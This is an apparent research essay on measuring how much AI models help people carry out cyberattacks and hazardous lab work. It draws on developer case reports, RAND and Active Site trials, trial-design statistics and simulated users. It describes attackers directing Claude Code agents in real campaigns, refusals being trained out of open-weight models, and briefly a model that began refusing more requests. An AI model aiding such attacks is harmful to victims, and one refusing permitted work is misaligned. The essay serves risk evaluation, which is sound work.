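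Attackers may still have used OpenAI's models that way. The Mexican attacker reportedly used GPT-4.1 as well as Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points, alongside ordinary tools, so each developer may see only part of an operation.

The two companies also disagree less than their tone suggests. Anthropic writes that the attacks in its September report relied on familiar methods, and that AI mainly changed how much labour they required. That is close to OpenAI's view, although Anthropic's report also describes attackers who found previously unknown software flaws with Claude's help.

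The long campaigns look unusual in a wider sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most people wanted help with preparation. This is a little like RAND's onboarding result, although the trial measured how much the help improved people's results, while this study describes what people asked for.

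But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more people with low or moderate skill using Claude in live operations.

### What case records can and can't establish

These records show that people do use AI models for harmful projects over weeks and months, returning after failures and carrying information from one session to the next. No trial has tested whether people do this. In the records, this use ranges from a skilled person asking for advice to someone setting a goal and mostly reviewing results.

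Records of real campaigns can't establish uplift. Anthropic's September report defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, but Anthropic only observed the attackers with AI. The actor in Vietnam had broad technical skills and might have broken into the same systems anyway, perhaps more slowly. Anthropic's claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement, not a comparison with a control group.

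The best evidence on this point comes from people who seemed unable to work without AI. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) who apparently couldn't build or repair its harder parts without Claude. If so, the uplift was large. But judging people's ability from what they ask an AI model is risky, because competent programmers also hand over work they could do themselves. Some of the developers in METR's second trial refused to work without AI.

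The records also don't show how many people tried and failed. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found. Guru and colleagues' larger sample contains only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, so people who gave up after a few messages are probably missing. The published reports would look the same whether ten successful campaigns came from 50 serious attempts or 50,000.

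Selection could also hide cases in which AI helped more. Developers can report only the attackers they catch, and the most careful ones may be the hardest to catch. Developers also can't see people who run openly available models on their own computers.

The same problem affects the finding that skill hardly matters. Guru and colleagues report that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the attacker's risk score, which combines threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. If Anthropic mostly notices accounts where either the person is skilled or the AI is doing a lot, the unskilled people in the sample will be those who got unusually large amounts of help, and skill will look less important than it is among everyone who tries.

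### Why the trial and the campaigns look so different

RAND deliberately left out experts, while several of the reported attackers had training or state backing. One of the Chinese-speaking operators was a student who had interned at a security company. Skilled people may also gain more from AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Across all skill levels, teams using AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams, and among elite teams they completed up to 4.1 times as many. Less skilled teams did worse with AI.

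This is the opposite of RAND's tentative finding that novices gain more. Teams in the contest chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have differed from the others in other ways. Both results could also be right, because a chatbot that explains the basics helps beginners most, while an agent that acts on instructions may help most when the instructions are good.

**Choice of target.** Real attackers can switch targets, while trial participants had to attack the system they were given. Analytics Insight's *Amazon Threat Intelligence Report* describes a campaign of about five weeks in which attackers of low to medium skill turned to easier targets whenever they met stronger defences. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of breaking into each target, trying 42 targets would give them an 88% chance of getting into at least one. An attacker who would almost always fail in RAND's trial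 can therefore succeed in a real campaign.

RAND's follow-up is the most direct evidence on models and tools. Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. On some of these challenges, almost everyone in the trial had failed, including technical people with AI and eight hours to work.

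Better models, an agent that could act for itself, or both were therefore enough to close the gap on these challenges without more time. RAND changed the two together, so the follow-up can't separate their effects. Attackers were already using agents when the trial began, since the criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 report and the espionage group both used Claude Code that year. This suggests that the trial, by giving participants only chatbots, understated what people could do even in 2025. Guru and colleagues found no difference in risk between people who used the chat interface and those who used the coding agent, but their score measures how worrying an account is, not how often its attacks work.

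The follow-up had no novices either. RAND's own researchers typed the prompts, and they knew the challenges could be solved. In at least one case, a model built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, which seems likely, but nobody has tested it with beginners.

No one was watching the practice systems for intruders. Real organisations may detect an attack and respond, and their defenders can use AI too, so RAND's results probably overstate what the same person or agent would achieve against a well-defended target. They are a better guide to the many systems that nobody patches or monitors.

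### When the agent does most of the work

RAND's trial ended in January 2026. By April, public models could solve all its challenges, and progress has continued since. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports UK AISI's estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete alone with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. UK AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take. If that rate held from August 2025, when the trial's newest models were current, to December 2026, the length would have grown about tenfold. Later models had already beaten earlier projections.

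Longer runs also improve results without requiring more skill from the user, who only has to pay for them. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with 7. Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens (units of text) a model could process and produce raised its performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

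When an attempt failed, a person used to have to come back and make the next one. An agent can now make many of those attempts in one session, reading the error and trying again without waiting for a person. For computer attacks, a one-session agent task therefore now resembles real use more closely than a trial in which people copy advice from a chatbot. Weeks of work still let an attacker reach more targets and spend more time inside each one, but the agent doesn't need those weeks to learn how to carry out the attack.

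In Anthropic's September 2026 cases, people still picked the targets, reviewed what the agents found and decided how to profit from it. A human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. A test of an agent working alone could still understate what a skilled person can do with it.

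## How to design a trial that lasts weeks

An AI agent can make many attempts at a computer attack in one session, but laboratory work is slower because cells take days to grow and a person usually has to handle them. Researchers who want to measure what weeks of AI help add to this work have to recruit people and follow them for that long. The result depends heavily on who gets the AI, what counts as success and how many people take part.

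### Who gets the AI, and when

The Active Site trial had parallel arms, so each person worked either with AI or without it for all eight weeks. In a crossover trial, each person does both, one after the other. In a within-person design, researchers randomly decide for each task whether the person may use AI, as in METR's trials with software developers. The last two designs compare people with themselves, so differences in ability matter less and the trial can be smaller. If each person's two results correlate at 0.5, a crossover trial needs only a quarter as many people as a parallel one.

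Learning complicates a trial that lasts weeks. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to wear off before giving the second, but people who learn to keep cells alive will still know how two weeks later. Suppose that without AI, 20% of people succeed at a task in the first half of a trial, and 40% succeed at a similar task in the second half because they have had practice. Suppose also that AI adds 10 percentage points in either half. The table shows what different designs would measure.

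| Design | Success with AI | Success without AI | Measured benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel arms | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Crossover, everyone starts without AI | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| Crossover, random order | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Crossover, random order, AI teaches its users well | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| Crossover, random order, AI users learn less | 40% | 25% | 15 |

If everyone starts without AI, the estimated effect of AI includes the benefit of practice and is three times the true effect. Amazon's crossover group always worked in that order. Randomising the order solves this only if people learn equally well with and without AI. In the last two rows, people who started with AI succeed 50% or 30% of the time once they lose it, instead of 40%, which makes the estimate too low or too high by half. Researchers could use only the first half of the trial, which is a valid parallel comparison,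 but they would lose the savings that made a crossover attractive.

Within-person designs have a similar weakness in the laboratory, where people can carry what they learn from AI into later tasks without it. Someone who learns sterile technique from an AI model during cell culture will still know it afterward, whereas fixing one software bug may do little to help a developer fix the next. Parallel arms, in which each participant works either with or without AI throughout, are therefore the safer choice for a trial lasting weeks. The measured benefit of AI then includes any effect on learning, which is right for someone who would keep using it.

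A useful variation would start everyone without AI and give it to a randomly chosen half after four weeks. That would test whether AI helps people who are already stuck recover, and the other half would show how many recover without it.

Developers could also randomise who gets a new model first. For the RAND-led study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift trials, one of whom pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway. Randomising early access could work well for studying office work or programming, but it would be much less useful for hazardous biology, because hardly any ordinary users attempt the relevant tasks.

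### What to count as success

Completing the whole project is the outcome closest to real harm, but researchers learn little from it if almost nobody finishes. Milestones capture partial progress if they are well chosen. In the Active Site trial, the milestones came fairly late in each task, so researchers couldn't use them to distinguish people who had made a good start from people who had made none. Counting every step a person reaches uses more of the data, but it can make AI look more useful than it is if AI mostly helps people begin.

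Average time to success can mislead because some people never succeed. Suppose a 40-day trial has ten people in each group. Without AI, four finish on day 20. With AI, four finish on day 15 and three more on day 35. Among those who finish, the average is 20 days without AI and almost 24 with it, so AI appears to slow people down. If everyone who doesn't finish is counted as taking all 40 days, the averages are 32 and 28.5, and AI appears to help. Hong and colleagues used the second method. But their participants worked on several tasks at once, so the time taken on one task partly reflects how people divided their attention.

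None of these outcomes measures how well people notice their own failures, which had a large effect in the retry model. Researchers could measure this easily by asking participants, before each sample goes for testing, how likely they think it is to pass. If AI users are confident about samples that fail, the AI may be making errors harder for them to notice.

### How many people a trial needs

Before the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. In the trial, only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three.

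The 18.8% came from separate guesses about each task. For people without AI, the researchers assumed success rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in cloning and 42% in virus production. The cell culture guess was almost exactly right, but the actual rates were 18% in cloning and 12% in virus production. Anyone who failed one task failed the whole sequence, so the errors compounded.

Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

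A standard formula shows how the required sample grows. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the number of people per group is approximately

8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. The table applies this to a doubling of the odds and to the effect the researchers planned for, which was an odds ratio of 2.9.

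| Success without AI | Success with AI, odds doubled | People per group | Success with AI, odds × 2.9 | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (cell culture) | 71% | 150 | 78% | 70 |
| 19% (planned for all three tasks) | 32% | 190 | 40% | 70 |
| 6.6% (observed for all three tasks) | 12% | 440 | 17% | 160 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 1,330 | 5.6% | 470 |

When success is rare, halving the success rate roughly doubles the number of participants needed. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, or about 55 per group in a two-group trial. That is too few for anything in this table, although studies that score people on a scale can use fewer.

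When success rates are low, a large ratio between them is hard to rule out, but a large gap in percentage points is easier to rule out. The Active Site trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, but it made a 10-point gain look unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then test whether the data rule it out, rather than reporting only that they found no significant difference.

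Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that a trial have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. From a baseline of 6.6%, that would mean 33% success, which a trial could detect with fewer than 50 people per group. Detecting a rise of 10 percentage points would require about 220 per group. How cautious the recommendation is therefore depends on the effect size researchers choose.

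The guidance also conflicts on how much evidence to require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a *p*-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact, to avoid false positives in a young field. A two-sided test at that level needs about twice as many people as the one-sided test above. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety testing, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The strict threshold makes sense for a scientific claim that AI helps, but it would be a risky rule for releasing models, because a small trial would nearly always fail to meet it and a developer could take that as a sign that the model is safe.

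Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer description to statistical power, and argue that regulators don't currently use uplift studies to make yes-or-no decisions. But developers do make such decisions, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Researchers can also learn more from each participant. In the Active Site trial's internet group, participants who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The researchers randomised morning and afternoon sessions separately for practical reasons, but they didn't stratify by reasoning score. Balancing the groups on such a score, or adjusting for it afterwards, would remove some of the noise. Larger pilot studies would also help show which tasks are so hard that almost everyone fails.

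### Dropouts, leaks and changing models

**Dropouts.** Twenty-five of the 153 Active Site participants left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with AI and 12 without. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and counted them as not finishing, which is sensible in a study of misuse because someone who gives up hasn't succeeded. Leaving dropouts out can bias the result in either direction. For example, if AI keeps struggling people from quitting, the AI group will end with more weak participants, and AI will look less useful than it is.

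People who refuse to join are harder to deal with, as METR found when developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A trial that might leave someone without AI for eight weeks could put off even more people, especially those who have learned to use it well.

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on participants' devices and on the network, and the two groups worked in separate spaces. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only control group later admitted using AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. If the group used AI no more than that, a true gain of 10 points would have been measured as about 9.9. If a third of the group had used AI as much as the AI group did, it would have been measured as 6.7.

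Participants may not admit to breaking the rules. Paskov's interviewees suggest monitoring the control arm and offering an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to using AI without penalty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that stronger incentives can greatly affect how well participants perform, but they also give the control arm more reason to cheat.

Participants can also pass on what they learned from AI to the control group. Researchers can prevent this by randomising whole groups, such as classes or laboratories, but members of a group tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less information. With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05 between members, the trial needs almost twice as many people as one that randomises individuals.

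Choosing the control arm is also getting harder. Most people no longer use an internet without AI. Giving the control arm last year's AI would be more realistic, but the trial would then measure only the latest improvement. One of Paskov's interviewees calls this a "boiling frog" problem, because each new model might look only slightly more helpful than the last while the total benefit becomes large. A trial with both control arms would avoid the problem but would need more participants.

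**Blinding.** Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect their effort, but assessors don't need to know who had it. In Active Site's trial, participants submitted samples under secret codes to two couriers who did no assessing, and the assessors received both groups' samples mixed together. Blinding is harder with written plans because the phrasing can reveal that an AI model helped.

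**New models.** Developers may release new models during a trial that lasts weeks. Active Site gave everyone in its AI group access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of having whatever models were current that summer. Developers can also change a model without announcing it. One of Paskov's interviewees described a model that began refusing more requests while the team was preparing its study. If participants start on different dates, such a change gives them different treatments.

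If developers agree to provide fixed versions, the models won't change during the trial and the result will be easier to interpret. A fixed version is probably better for a trial that informs a release decision, because the developer needs to know about one particular model. Letting the models change is more realistic for a forecast of what people will be able to do over a year.

### How trial conditions push the estimate up or down

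The table gives the probable effect of several Active Site conditions, compared with a real attempt, on the percentage-point gap between the groups. Nobody has measured these effects, so the directions are judgements.

| Condition | Effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | Down | A determined person would make more attempts and work harder at using the AI |
| Fixed hours | Down | Everyone can make fewer attempts |
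| No homework | Up | People without AI can't make up for slower searching by reading at home |
| No emails or forum questions | Up | Only the AI group can ask questions and get answers |
| Equipment and materials supplied | Up | Everyone skips a stage that would stop many people |
| Separate tasks | Up | A bad result in one task can't ruin the next |
| Four hours of AI training | Up or down | More practice than some beginners have, much less than a regular user has |

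In the retry model, allowing fewer attempts shrank the gap but raised the ratio, so fixing the hours in a trial may make AI look less important in percentage points but more important as a ratio.

A trial that supplies the laboratory can't detect whether AI helps people obtain one. Suppose AI raises success at the bench from 10% to 20%, but only one person in five could get a working laboratory. The whole project then succeeds 4% of the time with AI and 2% without, so the gap is 2 points rather than 10, but the ratio is still 2. If AI also raised the chance of obtaining a laboratory from 20% to 30%, the project would succeed 6% of the time with AI, and the ratio would be 3.

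Researchers could test some of these conditions experimentally. For example, they could randomly give some AI users four hours of training and others forty to see how much practice matters. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying training, tools and chances for repeated use. Doing so would also help show whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI in the real world, which Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, wrote for METR in February 2026 that we don't yet know.

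### Trials twice a year

Righetti's main concern is that a trial takes months, far longer than companies usually have before a release. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. He proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year at first. Companies would still test each new model with quick benchmarks, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks predict what people can do. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models came out. Each new AI group would need a control group recruited at the same time, since people's skill with AI and the tools available to them keep changing.

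In his view, the shortage of people who can run trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Models often beat a new benchmark within months, so the money spent on one provides reassurance only briefly.

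This may be too optimistic about larger trials. At about $12,400 per participant, a trial with the 880 people needed to detect a doubling of the odds from a 6.6% baseline would cost about $11 million. The real figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place, which is true if everyone can choose among several models. Measuring how much each model helps, however, requires a separate group for each.

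Results can also arrive late. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. If trials started every six months and took as long to report, results for a model released just after one began might not arrive for 14 months. Experienced teams should be faster, and they could share results with developers before publishing.

### Releases that can't be reversed

The proposal assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model gives dangerous help, the company can tighten its safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. He says the assumption fails if a release can't be undone, too much is at stake between trials, or the wait for the next trial is too long.

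Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, clearly fall under the first exception. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 501 billion parameters that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average. If a later trial found that Beam greatly helped beginners, Reflection AI could publish a safer version, but it couldn't recall existing copies or stop people from training the refusals out of them.

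For these models, developers have to run the trial before they publish the weights. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still add safeguards, and publish the weights once the trial's results are in. That would delay publication by months, which would hurt a company competing with other open models.

Evidence from a stronger model could shorten the wait. If beginners gained little from a more capable model with its safeguards off, they would probably gain little from a weaker open one. But users can give an open model new tools and further training after its release, so the stronger model would need to be clearly more capable. The developer could also run a trial comparing the new model with an existing open one, to show that the new one adds little. But small increases from one model to the next can add up to a large one, so the trial would still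 need a group without AI.

Even with a closed model, the assumption is only partly true. A company can block further help, but it can't take back what people have already learned. Someone who got past the hardest step with the model's help in the months before a trial's results came out might no longer need it.

### Predicting human results without a trial

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, then running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This fits well with Righetti's proposal. But data would be scarce, because two trials a year, each of one model, would produce only six data points in three years. The older trials would also involve models and users unlike the current ones. Testing several models in separate groups would help, but it would require more participants.

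They also propose checking whether results on a harmless task predict results on similar tasks before applying them to a dangerous one. In one place they suggest that the harmless task should explain at least 25% of the variation in results, a correlation of 0.5, but elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. A correlation that low seems far too weak a basis for deciding whether to release a model. Nobody can safely measure uplift on the dangerous task itself, so applying the results to it still requires a judgement about how similar the tasks are.

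### Simulated users

A developer could also have an AI model play the part of the human user, which would take hours instead of weeks. The best evidence on whether this works comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who dealt with an AI agent on 165 airline and shopping tasks. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

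The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and four models trained to imitate people or their style of conversation did worse than the best general-purpose models.

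Some simulators matched people more closely on success rates than on behaviour. For tasks of similar difficulty, the best simulators differed from people by about 10 percentage points on average, while groups of people differed from each other by about 8. That accuracy may be good enough for finding faults in a customer-service agent. But in a trial like Active Site's, doubling the odds of success would have raised the success rate by only about 6 points, so a 10-point error could hide the effect or create a false one.

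*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar tasks, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that simulated players of the board game Othello only partly matched real ones. Both usually got the correct move when they asked for it. But when players thought aloud, the assistant was less likely to give the answer to real players and more likely to give it to simulated ones.

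Laboratory trials would be harder to simulate than any of these. An AI model playing a beginner already knows a lot of biology, so it may describe a failed experiment much better than a real beginner could. It also can't do the physical lab work, or replace the control arm, whose participants must work without AI. Paskov's interviewees suggest a more modest use for AI agents as test participants in pilot studies, which could reveal confusing instructions or unintended shortcuts before researchers pay people to take part.

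### Logging people's work as they go

Another way to save time is to record at regular intervals what real participants would do, and grade those answers before the trial ends, as Zhang and colleagues did with half-hourly checkpoints. The AI group kept improving on most tests, so stopping early would usually have understated the benefit. Early answers were only a rough guide to final ones and were more useful for showing how the benefit changed over time.

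In a laboratory trial, researchers could grade people's plans each week. The later analysis of cloning in the Active Site trial suggests that these grades would predict failure well but success poorly, because more than half of the AI users with workable plans failed too. Weekly grading could show long before week eight that people with unworkable plans would probably fail, as long as they didn't change those plans. For everyone else, researchers would still have to wait for the results of the lab work.
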